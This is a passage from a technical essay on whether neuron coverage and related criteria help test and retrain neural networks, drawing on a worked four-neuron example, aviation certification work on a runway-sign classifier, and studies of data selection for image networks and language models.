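The best reply to Harel-Canada and colleagues is that their experiment added coverage as a second goal to an attack that already searches directly for wrong answers. An attack with a second goal will usually succeed less often, whatever that goal is. To show that coverage is especially harmful, they would have needed to compare it with another added goal of the same weight. Their experiment also can't show whether coverage helps a tester find situations that an attack would never produce, such as an unusual road layout, because every test was a slightly altered copy of an existing image.

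A defender could also say that neuron coverage is the crudest of the criteria. Yuan and colleagues argue that test generation should instead aim for a wider spread of outputs across each layer, which NLC measures. But Kim and colleagues have questioned the theory behind NLC and the experiments supporting it, so it can't yet be relied on as a replacement.

Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation, but they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making it the objective. A single image with both a vehicle and a stop sign can activate the neurons for both, they point out, so a program can maximise coverage without testing either alone. They recommend searching for several qualities at once, including natural images and varied outputs. Coverage could still help in such a search, for example in choosing between two realistic images, but its inventors had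 a much larger role in mind.

### A criterion that ignores the neurons

Byun and colleagues measure coverage of the inputs instead of the network. They train a variational autoencoder, a separate network that compresses each image into a few numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image. They divide the range of each number into sections that contain equal shares of the training data, and count the combinations of sections that the tests hit:

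```
manifold combination coverage = (combinations hit) / k^d
```

With d = 2 values per image and k = 10 sections for each value, there are 100 combinations. In one example, Byun and colleagues selected 45 of 49 digit images, which covered 34 of the combinations. The score stays the same when developers retrain the network under test. A missing combination is also easier to interpret than an inactive neuron, because the autoencoder can produce an image for it. In the example, the researchers had deliberately left out the 2s and 6s, and some of the missing combinations corresponded to those digits.

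They compared this criterion with structural ones on nine networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or predict a steering angle. They selected tests from an existing pool of between 55,000 and 91,000 images, going through it in random order and keeping each image that raised coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. They then repeated the selection, starting with the images the network was least certain about. The table shows the share of selected tests that exposed a failure in the ResNet-32 networks, with each criterion at its best setting.

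| Selection method | Digits | Photographs | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.0% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
| k-multisection | 7.7% | 10.1% | 35.0% |
| Manifold combination | 7.7% | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 26.6% | 17.8% | not applicable |
| Least certain first, with manifold combination | 28.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Least certain first, no coverage criterion | 40.9% | 43.3% | 55.7% |

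On digits and photographs, no purely structural criterion was meaningfully better than random selection. On steering, the manifold criterion did best among the methods that went through the pool in random order. The results probably understate some criteria, because the calculation seems to divide by 10,000 even when a criterion selected fewer tests. Neuron coverage, for example, has a share of only 0.1% on one digit network, most likely because it soon ran out of images that raised the score.

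The last row is the most useful comparison for a tester. On all nine networks, choosing the images with the least certain outputs exposed more failures than combining this method with any coverage criterion. For classifiers, the method needs only the network's output, so testers don't have to record neuron activations.

However, counting failures favours choosing tests by uncertainty, because a thousand images that the network is uncertain about may all expose the same weakness. Byun and colleagues also measured how closely each suite's mix of labels matched that of the training data, where 1 is a perfect match. On the ResNet-32 steering network, the match was 0.69 for uncertainty alone and 0.81 when they added the manifold criterion. A criterion based on the inputs may therefore be worth using to keep a suite varied, even if it finds fewer failures.

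*CIT4DNN* extends the same idea by generating new inputs from combinations of a generative model's internal values. It aims for varied tests that include rare cases. Structural criteria don't directly measure variety or whether rare cases are included.

### Guidance against simpler methods

An experiment meant to show that coverage guidance helps should compare it with a simpler search that gets the same amount of time. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found DeepHunter, a coverage-guided method, less effective than PGD, an attack that ignores coverage. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that guided methods succeed because they search for errors, not because they use coverage.

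The language-model experiment of Ren and colleagues is more favourable to guided testing, since their combined guidance found 1.29 times as many errors as random mutation did. But the experiment compared the methods on equal numbers of texts rather than equal running times. If the guided method takes more than 1.29 times as long per text, random mutation finds more errors in the same time. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the same results, describes the extra time for a single criterion on classification as moderate. On translation and summarisation, the combined guidance took about 3.5 times as long as guidance by neuron coverage alone.

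*Fuzzing the brain* is better designed to settle the question because it compares eleven strategies, including simple ones that use no coverage signal. The paper questions whether neuron activations are very informative about a network's outputs, and it calls for coverage that rewards outputs close to a safety limit or different from earlier ones. Eight years after DeepXplore, Guo and colleagues still list the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. A tester with limited time therefore has little reason to prefer coverage guidance to a direct search for errors, although a direct search is no better at finding realistic situations that the suite has missed.

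### When a new test is evidence

A new test provides information about the network only if the input could occur in use and the expected answer comes from a source that doesn't share the network's mistakes. A white road image with an old steering angle meets neither condition, however many neurons it activates. The input (0.8, 0.8) meets the first if the application allows two high values together, and it meets the second because the requirements specify "positive" as the answer. Adding it to tests A, B and C covers h3 and confirms one required answer.

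Even a valid test may reveal little about the neuron it was meant to cover. For (1, 0.65), h3 outputs 0.15, y is 0.65, and the network gives the required answer, "positive", mainly because of h1. If training had given h3 a weight of −2 in y instead of 2, y would be 0.05 and the test would still pass. At (0.8, 0.8), the same fault would change y from 0.2 to −0.2, and the test would fail. Both inputs cover h3, but only the test at (0.8, 0.8) would detect that its weight had the wrong sign. A tester can check whether a test depends on a neuron by switching the neuron off, or reversing its weight, and seeing whether the test's result changes.

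A test can also be useful without adding coverage. A coverage-guided program would discard the input (0.7, 0.7) because it activates no new neuron, yet it is the only one of these inputs that the four-neuron network gets wrong.

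## When is a missing requirement the cause?

At (0.8, 0.9), the four-neuron network computes h2 = 0.1 and h3 = 0.2, so y = −0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.3 and the answer is "positive". Without h3, y would be −0.1 and the answer "not positive". Tests A, B and C never activated h3, so the original suite did not reveal this behaviour. Whether it is a fault depends on what the network is supposed to do.

Suppose a strict specification requires "positive" exactly when x1 exceeds x2. The network's answer of "positive" at (0.8, 0.9) is then wrong. But the application may also need a "positive" when both readings are high, even though nobody wrote that down. A broad specification would add "or when both inputs exceed 0.6". Under the broad specification, the network's answer is correct and the strict specification was missing a requirement.

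Coverage data can't be used to tell which specification is right, because under both, tests A, B and C pass, h3 is a gap, and (0.8, 0.9) closes it. Alternatively, the equipment may never produce two high readings at once. The missing requirement would then be a limit on the input domain, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, and no input within that limit activates h3.

The tester has to look outside the network to find out which is true. An engineer who knows the application may be able to answer at once. The tester can also check the training labels. If labellers marked inputs with two high readings as "positive", they were probably following a rule that is missing from the specification. But labellers make mistakes, so the labels don't prove that the application needs that rule.

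### Writing a requirement for a network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. Developers can still state where the network must work, how often it may be wrong, and what it must do when conditions are poor.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel do this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* for a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The table lists some of their criteria beside made-up ones for the four-neuron network.

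| Part of the requirement | Four-neuron network | Runway-sign network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input domain | x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1 | Colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, with signs 10 to 30 pixels high |
| Conditions | Both sensors are working | Normal lighting and clear visibility |
| Tolerated errors | Right for at least 95% of inputs | Finds more than 95% of signs |
| Disturbance | Same answer when an input shifts by up to 0.05, unless the required answer changes | In poor light or visibility, detects the sign correctly or reports nothing |

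The definition of an error rate determines which errors it counts. Dmitriev and colleagues call their 95% figure "precision", which normally means the share of reported signs that are real. But they define it as the share of real signs that the network finds, so reporting a sign that isn't there doesn't lower the figure. Their robustness tests partly make up for this by including images of other objects that carry text, in which the network must find no sign.

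An average can also hide a serious weakness. The four-neuron network answers "positive" for a small triangle of inputs where x2 is at least as high as x1, which makes up 4.2% of the domain. Under the strict specification, all of these answers are wrong. Under the broad one they are right, but the triangle should be about twice as large. If inputs are spread evenly over the domain, the results are:

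| Specification | Right for all inputs | Right when both inputs exceed 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 95.8% | 74% |
| Broad | 96.2% | 76% |

The network therefore meets a 95% requirement under two specifications that contradict each other. It would fail under both if it had to reach 95% in the cases where both inputs exceed 0.6. Error rates are more useful when developers set one for each important condition.

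A requirement about disturbances can expose a fault before anyone has settled the specification. At (0.7, 0.95), y is 0.05 and the answer is "positive". If x1 drops to 0.65, y falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes "not positive". The answer shouldn't change under either specification, because the strict one requires "not positive" for both inputs and the broad one requires "positive" for both.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for a wider set of requirements that also covers security, interfaces with other equipment, and the detection of inputs from outside the domain. Developers must state the range of every operating condition, and the range of one condition may depend on the value of another, as in x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5. Experts in the application and in the network then review the ranges. Separate requirements apply to the data, including their origin, the accuracy of their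 labels, and whether they represent the intended use.

### Turning an activation pattern into a rule

An expert can judge a proposed requirement more easily than they can judge a neuron. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2019) presents a way to derive proposed requirements from neurons, using rules of the form "if these neurons are active and those are inactive, the output has this property".

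The method works because a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive. Each full activation pattern therefore corresponds to a region of inputs with straight boundaries, and a solver can check whether the whole region has the property. A program can start with the pattern of one input and use the solver to try to prove that every input with that pattern has the property. If the proof succeeds, the program drops neurons from the pattern for as long as the property can still be proved, so that the pattern covers more inputs. Gopinath and colleagues also train a decision tree on many recorded activations to find candidate patterns for a single layer, and then try to prove that those patterns guarantee the property.

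In test A, only h1 is active and the answer is "positive". The program can drop the other three neurons from the rule, because h2 is always zero when h1 is active, and neither h3 nor h4 can lower y. The rule becomes "if h1 is active, the answer is positive". Since h1 is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2, the answer is positive whenever x1 exceeds x2. Both specifications require this, so the proof shows that the network meets that requirement throughout the domain, which no number of individual tests could show.

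The pattern at (0.8, 0.9), with h2 and h3 active, is harder to turn into a rule. In this region the network computes:

```
y = −(x2 − x1) + 2·(x1 + x2 − 1.5) = 3·x1 + x2 − 3
```

The solver finds a counterexample at (0.6, 1), which has the same pattern but makes y equal to −0.2. Adding the condition that both inputs exceed 0.75 is enough to make y positive. Inputs where x1 exceeds x2 are already "positive", and so are ties above 0.75, because h3 is then active and h2 is not. The rule is therefore that if both inputs exceed 0.75, the answer is "positive".

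An engineer who knows the application can now say whether this behaviour is wanted. Under the strict specification, the rule describes a fault whenever x1 doesn't exceed x2. Under the broad one, the rule is part of the missing requirement. The proof follows from the network's weights, so it holds even if the network is faulty.

Copying the rule into the specification would be a mistake. The network would then meet the new requirement automatically, and the threshold would be 0.75 even if the application needs 0.6. The answer at (0.7, 0.7), which is wrong under the broad specification, would no longer count as an error.

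For an image network, the boundaries of a region may involve thousands of pixel values, too many for any expert to judge. The expert can instead look at images that fall in the region, but then has to guess what they have in common. Network size also limits the solver here, just as it does when searching for an input that activates a neuron.

Aviation engineers have a procedure for requirements that emerge during development. They call a requirement "derived" if it doesn't trace to a higher-level one. EASA asks developers to validate each derived requirement and pass it to the people who design the whole system and assess its safety. The rule about two high readings would be a derived requirement if the engineers kept it.

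### The runway-sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues consider three uses of their classifier, with different safety levels under DO-178C. A system that only reads signs out to the pilot could be level D, which requires no structural coverage. One that can brake the aircraft automatically would be level C, and one that steers an autonomous aircraft would be level A or B.

For the level D version, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the training data as part of the requirements, because the data determine what the network does. Reviewers check the images against the written requirements. The test images are in folders named after the requirement they test, so a reviewer can spot any requirement without a test. Dmitriev and colleagues mention neuron coverage only as a candidate for higher levels and say it needs further analysis.

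Dmitriev and colleagues used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real images taken from videos. On the combined tests, the network found more than 99% of the signs. The real images alone would be weak evidence for the 95% requirement. If each showed one sign, a network that finds only 95% of signs would have a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of passing all 50 tests. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 tests without a failure, or about 3,000 if the requirement is 99.9%. These figures also assume that the tests are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet. Dmitriev and colleagues present the real-image test as a demonstration of the method rather than a full trial.

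In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues extend the design to level C, which requires statement coverage. They conclude that no relevant coverage metric exists for their networks and that source code coverage would not be representative. They also consider it practically infeasible to identify a network's derived requirements directly. Instead of measuring coverage, they add a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks.

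The networks have different designs. Different people developed them in different programming languages, with training images from two different flight simulators. The monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little:

```
overlap = (area shared by both boxes) / (total area covered by the two boxes)
```

Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. The limit therefore reflects how often the networks agree, and the paper doesn't show that danger starts at that limit. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is half a width to the side of the other, since their overlap is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The paper also reports a mean overlap of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which is an error because a score between 0 and 1 with that mean can't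 have a standard deviation above 0.47.

Dmitriev and colleagues count 23 objectives in their level C analysis. They say they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model, and justified five by the two-network design. But in their detailed table, they use the design to justify only four: derived requirements, traceability, and two kinds of test coverage. For the fifth, which concerns how software components interact, they recommend conventional analysis.

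### What a second network can't catch

A second network is useful when its mistakes differ from the first network's. Suppose the four-neuron network runs beside the simpler one that outputs only h1 − h2. At (0.8, 0.9), the simpler network outputs −0.1 and answers "not positive", so a monitor would block the result. The disagreement would alert the engineers to the question of two high readings.

Using two networks offers little protection against a requirement that both teams are missing. If both teams had worked from the strict specification when the application needed the broad one, both networks would probably have answered "not positive", and the monitor would have passed the wrong answer.

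The runway-sign project may be missing a data requirement. The level C version keeps the earlier functional requirements, which include recognising signs less than 75 metres away, but its new data requirements list only distances from 10 to 16 metres. Both datasets could satisfy every data requirement without containing a sign at 50 metres. An engineer can find this gap by comparing the two lists of requirements, without examining any neurons.

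Dmitriev and colleagues measure another kind of coverage. Their software links each image to the data requirements it satisfies, such as fog, dusk or a particular airport, and charts how well the dataset covers them, so a tester can see what kind of image is missing. But the score depends on whether the tester counts conditions separately or in combination. The list has three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways position. Four well-chosen images could include every value at least once, but covering every combination would take 1,296. Some combinations, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter.

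Regulators may also be reluctant to accept the two-network argument, which allows each network to meet only level D although the whole system is level C. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA doesn't lower the level of a machine-learning component simply because it is part of a larger system. Using two dissimilar networks with a monitor is a better reason to lower the level, but a developer could not assume that regulators would approve it.

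### What regulators want instead of structural coverage

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, presented their paper at the European Rotorcraft Forum. They argue that classical structural coverage no longer distinguishes between test suites because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

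This is true of code coverage but not of neuron coverage with a threshold, because test A activates only one of the four neurons in the example. Test suites can differ in neuron coverage, but the difference has little to do with whether the network meets its requirements.

EASA's main alternative is "learning assurance", which requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. The evidence concerns the requirements, the data, the training and the test results. When Dmitriev and colleagues compared their level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance, they found no counterpart to the two coverage objectives they had justified with the two-network design.

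The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more emphasis on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects developers to write requirements about six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended domain
- the expected error in use
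- the statistical confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

None of the six refers to individual neurons. The FAA has already agreed on a method of compliance for one small network, a level D system from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins. The agreement shows that existing procedures can accommodate a network whose advice a pilot can ignore, but it is little evidence that they can accommodate systems that act on their own.

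Some researchers still pursue coverage. The University of Stuttgart's *CoVernet* project, which began in 2025, starts from the objection that neuron coverage doesn't show whether tests have reached all of a network's operating domain. It proposes "behavioural coverage", which would measure how thoroughly tests have explored the network's decisions. The project's public description gives no formula or results.

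In the four-neuron example, such a measure might list the triangle where the network outputs "positive" although x2 is higher, and show that tests A, B and C never reached it. That would be more informative than "h3 is inactive". But if the measure takes its list of behaviours from the network, the list will include faulty behaviour and leave out anything the network should do but doesn't. The tester would still need the specification to identify these faults and omissions.

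### Rules and standards in late 2026

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, a general framework for systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

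EASA (2026) is also revising its concept paper. It released a draft third edition in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds systems that can operate with little or no human involvement. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

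Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also initially exclude machine learning from levels A and B. DO-178C requires the most structural coverage at those two levels.

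## When does more training data help?

The four-neuron network outputs "not positive" at (0.7, 0.7), but the broad specification requires "positive". Testing the network on this input reveals the mistake without changing the network, whereas training on it may change the weights and therefore the outputs for other inputs.

When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer usually fixes it. But retraining a network on a failed test does not necessarily make it more robust, as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out. The example shows one reason. At (0.7, 0.7), the weighted sum inside h3 is −0.1, so h3 is inactive and training on this input alone can't adjust its weights. The input (0.8, 0.8) does activate h3. The network already answers it correctly, but most training methods keep moving correct answers further from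 the borderline, and here that would raise h3's constant. Once the constant passes −1.4, (0.7, 0.7) activates h3 too. Developers may therefore need examples from all around a failure.

### What retraining does to the tests

Suppose retraining changes only h3's constant, from −1.5 to −1.2. At (0.7, 0.7), h3 now outputs 0.2 and y is 0.4, so the network gives the required answer. But if the developers trained on that input, the correct answer is only weak evidence that the network handles other inputs correctly, because a network can memorise individual examples. They can keep the input to check that later versions still get it right, but it is no longer an independent test.

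Developers should therefore set some newly collected data aside for testing before they retrain. With video, each recording should be used entirely for training or entirely for testing, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

The old tests also need to be rerun, since retraining can make correct results wrong. At (0.55, 0.9), the original network's output is y = −0.35, which is correctly "not positive". After retraining, h3 outputs 0.25 and y rises to 0.15, so the result becomes "positive", which is wrong under the broad specification.

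Retraining also changes coverage. The same tests, A, B, C and (0.7, 0.7), activated two of the four neurons before retraining and activate three afterwards, so developers have to measure coverage again. For multisection and boundary coverage, the new training data also change the ranges that define the score.

### Using activations to decide what to collect

Ashmore and Banks suggested comparing how a network processes its training data with how it processes a separate set of data. Developers can run both sets through the network and count the activation patterns. The counts below are made up for the original four-neuron network, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 unlabelled recordings from actual use.

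| Active neurons | Training data | Recordings from use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 only | 4,980 | 470 |
| h2 only | 4,990 | 465 |
| h1 and h3 | 18 | 35 |
| h2 and h3 | 12 | 30 |

The last pattern makes up 3% of the recordings but only 0.12% of the training data. The next step is to label the 30 recordings that show it. If the network gets them all right, more training examples of this pattern may add little. If it gets many wrong, the developers can search more recordings for the pattern, label the matches, and use some for training and the rest for testing. About 300 more training examples would bring the pattern's share of the training data to 3%.

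In a large network, where almost every input can have its own pattern, developers can rank the unlabelled inputs by surprise adequacy instead.

### Labelling costs at Hyundai

Labels are especially expensive when people have to mark every pixel of an image. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a Hyundai network that divides road images into lanes, road markings, vehicles and other classes. At the public prices they quote, having three people label every frame of a one-second video would cost about $300 to $600.

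The study used the Mahalanobis version of surprise, which summarises the training activations of each class by their average and covariance. It ranked images almost identically to the likelihood-based version but processed about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249.

Kim and colleagues scored the network by how much the areas it marked overlapped with the labelled areas, using the same ratio as the runway-sign monitor. The network tended to score lower on more surprising images, with correlations from −0.46 for lanes to −0.72 for the road surface. The most surprising images showed complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the least surprising showed mostly bare road.

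They then simulated a team that accepts the network's output as correct for the least surprising test images instead of labeling them. Even when the team skipped half the labels, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. When it skipped 40%, the average overlap for vehicles in the skipped images was almost 0.9.

The limit of 0.5 is lenient, because an output that misses nearly half a vehicle can still pass. The method also misses any mistake on an image that looks familiar to the network. Kim and colleagues could count these missed mistakes only because they had all the labels, so another team would need a pilot study on its own network before relying on such savings.

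The study's retraining experiment is less encouraging. Kim and colleagues started with 16,750 training images and added 10%, 20% or 30% more. They drew the additions from the most surprising images, from the least surprising ones, or at random from all the candidates. The table gives the overlap for vehicle bodies, which was 0.383 before any additions.

| Images added | Most surprising | Least surprising | Random |
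| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 20% | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 30% | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Every addition helped, but each way of choosing images gave the best score once. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help most when a team can add only a few, but at 10% these images scored only 0.002 higher than the least surprising ones. Each figure comes from a single run, and doubling the number of surprising images lowered the score by 0.008, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were at least as large as the effect of surprise.

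All the added images contained more than 1,000 vehicle pixels, and this simple selection rule may explain much of the gain. To test this, Kim and colleagues would have needed to add the same number of images chosen without regard to vehicles.

### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), not the Yan and colleagues discussed earlier, tested whether retraining for coverage improves a network. They used DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, to alter training images, for example by blurring, rotating or brightening them. They kept the altered images that raised coverage and that the network misclassified, and added them to the training data in batches, so each new dataset had at least as much coverage as the one before. They retrained the original network on each dataset and measured its quality, mainly by how it responded to adversarial examples. *Revisiting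 Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* describes this experiment and repeats it.

The networks did not improve steadily as coverage rose. DeepHunter found fewer failures than PGD, the gradient-based attack, and was less effective at improving robustness through retraining.

The replication used four image datasets and networks with between 3,246 and 33.7 million weights, and again found no measure of quality that improved steadily with coverage. It also tested the effect of coverage more directly. In each round, the researchers measured coverage on the latest version of the network and retrained it on misclassified images that raised coverage. They then repeated the process with misclassified images that did not. The results did not differ significantly at the usual 0.05 level on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

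A small experiment can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. The procedure also keeps every image that qualifies, so the two sets may differ in size. But if coverage were a good guide to useful training data, the experiment should have shown a clearer advantage.

Gradient-based attacks produced significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. But networks retrained on the attacks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures found by the attacks. The same was true when DeepHunter could change only contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. Which method makes a network more robust therefore depends on the kind of alteration the network needs to handle.

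Retraining with either method also lowered accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), though the p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop. Developers who expect blurred images in use have good reason to train on them, but these experiments give little reason to choose those images by coverage.

### Coverage as a training goal

Training can also reward coverage directly. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested the idea that attacks exploit parts of a network that training left unused. Their measure looks at each neuron's weighted sums, before the ReLU, and is highest when these spread evenly over a fixed interval:

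```
coverage of a neuron = −KL(even spread over the interval, actual spread of its sums)
minimise (training error) − ν × (average coverage of all neurons)
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The parameter ν sets the weight given to coverage, and Piat and colleagues used 100. They compared networks trained this way with ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD's adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy with no attack, under PGD, and under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack designed to raise coverage as well.

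| Images | Attack | Ordinary training | Coverage training | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | None | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| | PGD | 24% | 47% | 88% |
| | Carlini–Wagner with coverage | 71% | 46% | 92% |
| Clothing | None | 93% | 92% | 86% |
| | PGD | 7% | 18% | 91% |
| | Carlini–Wagner with coverage | 59% | 29% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| | PGD | 13% | 28% | 71% |
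| | Carlini–Wagner with coverage | 57% | 24% | 78% |

Coverage training roughly doubled accuracy under PGD and barely reduced it on unaltered images. But it made the networks much more vulnerable to the attack that also raised coverage, so the paper's statement that coverage training slightly improved every measure of robustness is wrong.

Training on PGD examples worked far better. Adding the coverage term when generating those examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy under PGD to 65% on house numbers, 54% on clothing and 34% on CIFAR-10. Oddly, the PGD-trained clothing network was more accurate under attack (91%) than without one (86%). An attack that searches for the worst small change should not improve accuracy, so the attack may not have worked properly on that network.

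Piat and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is not a relevant way to measure or improve robustness. However, their experiment concerns deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show whether coverage training helps with rare but natural conditions.

### Training data for missing features

Coverage has given better results for language models when developers measure it with the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. *Less is Enough* starts with a reference set of texts about the intended task and uses a language model to pick out the relevant features:

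```
feature coverage = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in the reference set)
```

For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts based on the feature's description. The program picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and gives both to the language model as examples for writing more. The program keeps only the new texts that activate the feature strongly enough.

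The method beat seven other ways of generating training data on all four tasks in the study. For detecting toxic requests, it scored 62.6% on a measure that rewards finding such requests with few false alarms, compared with 58.8% for the best alternative. To separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity, the researchers generated 200 texts each time but spread them over 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. The score rose with each increase in coverage.

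But for the same Llama model and task, the paper also reports a score of only 49.1% with another set of generated texts, lower than six of the seven alternatives. That set may have contained fewer texts per feature, since the score also rose when the researchers generated more of them. So the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the settings.

Selecting from existing data makes it simpler to compare a method with random selection. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses features to choose a varied set of training examples. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) refines this by giving less credit for each further example of a feature. For instance, if the total credit is the square root of the total activation, three examples with an activation of 1 each add 1, 0.41 and 0.32 in turn.

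Cui and colleagues selected 50,000 of 939,000 examples and used them to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. On average over nine benchmarks, models trained on this selection scored higher than models trained on 50,000 random examples or on the full set. With the 8-billion-weight model, the selection also scored 0.98 points higher than one made by MIG, a method that uses topic labels to choose varied examples. Cui and colleagues' method also favours examples with a high quality score and controls their length, so the gain over random selection can't all be credited to coverage.

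Rare features may not be the best ones to look for. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) instead selected 100 examples in which the most prominent features were strong. They used another model to judge the trained models' answers against a standard set of answers, and also ran ordinary benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen: answers preferred | Qwen: benchmarks | Llama: answers preferred | Llama: benchmarks |
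| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 random examples | 12.00% | 40.80 | 0.00% | 24.13 |
| 100 with prominent features | 13.66% | 41.17 | 0.95% | 23.70 |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 15.60% | 41.10 | 0.28% | 23.85 |
| All examples | 12.16% | 42.58 | 0.31% | 26.85 |

GRAPE, which chooses examples similar to what the model would already write, did better than Swift and Psounis's method on one model's answers and worse on the other's. The judge compared only 300 answers per model, so 0.95% is about three answers. With so few examples, selecting by prominent features beat random selection on three of the four measures, but only by small margins.

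A high coverage score alone is weaker evidence that more training data will help. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) generated texts for a list of safety-related features and covered 99.74% of the list, more than the same amount of natural or randomly generated safety text. But a high score was almost guaranteed, because the method wrote texts for those features and checked that the texts activated them. To show that the data are useful, developers have to train a model on them and test its behaviour.

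### Conditions missing from both sets

All these methods have difficulty detecting a condition missing from both the training data and the data used for comparison. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that a test set may achieve high neuron coverage simply because it shares the training set's biases. If a network learned only from daytime images, it may have no neurons that respond specifically to night scenes. A daytime test set can then activate every neuron without revealing that night scenes are missing.

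Tests A and B activate both neurons of the simpler network that outputs only h1 − h2, so its coverage is 100%, whereas the same tests cover only half of the four-neuron network. Yet the simpler network misclassifies (0.8, 0.9) as "not positive" under the broad specification. An activation monitor may not help either, since this input makes h1 output 0 and h2 output 0.1, just as (0.2, 0.3) does.

Collecting more data from the same source doesn't correct an accuracy estimate if that source doesn't match the conditions of use. Suppose a network is right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and 30% of its use is at night. Its true accuracy is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% = 93.3%. A daytime test set will give an estimate close to 99%, and adding more daytime images will narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 93.3%.

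Goldman and Tsotsos express this with a formula for the average squared error of an accuracy estimate:

```
squared error = (average of ρ²) × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²
```

N is the number of possible images, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the network's results, which is at most 1/4. The correlation ρ measures whether images that the network gets right are more likely to enter the sample. If ρ is 0.1 and the sample contains half of all possible images, the squared error is about 0.0025, no better than for a random sample of 100 images.

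Goldman and Tsotsos go too far in inferring that testers need half of all possible images to be confident of coming within 5 percentage points. The correlation ρ cannot stay at 0.1 when the sample is a tiny fraction of all images. By their own upper limit, ρ would be at most about 0.000003 for a billion images out of 10²⁰. But even a correlation that small can make the estimate badly wrong, and testers can't calculate it from the sample alone.

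Finding what both datasets omit requires information from outside them. Developers can compare the data with a list of required operating conditions, such as night driving, or label a random sample of inputs from actual use. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of collecting every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year. If the images change little from year to year, they can be used to make a fair estimate of a network's accuracy at that hospital. Applying the estimate to a neighbouring hospital requires evidence that its X-rays are similar.

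## When should the network itself be changed?

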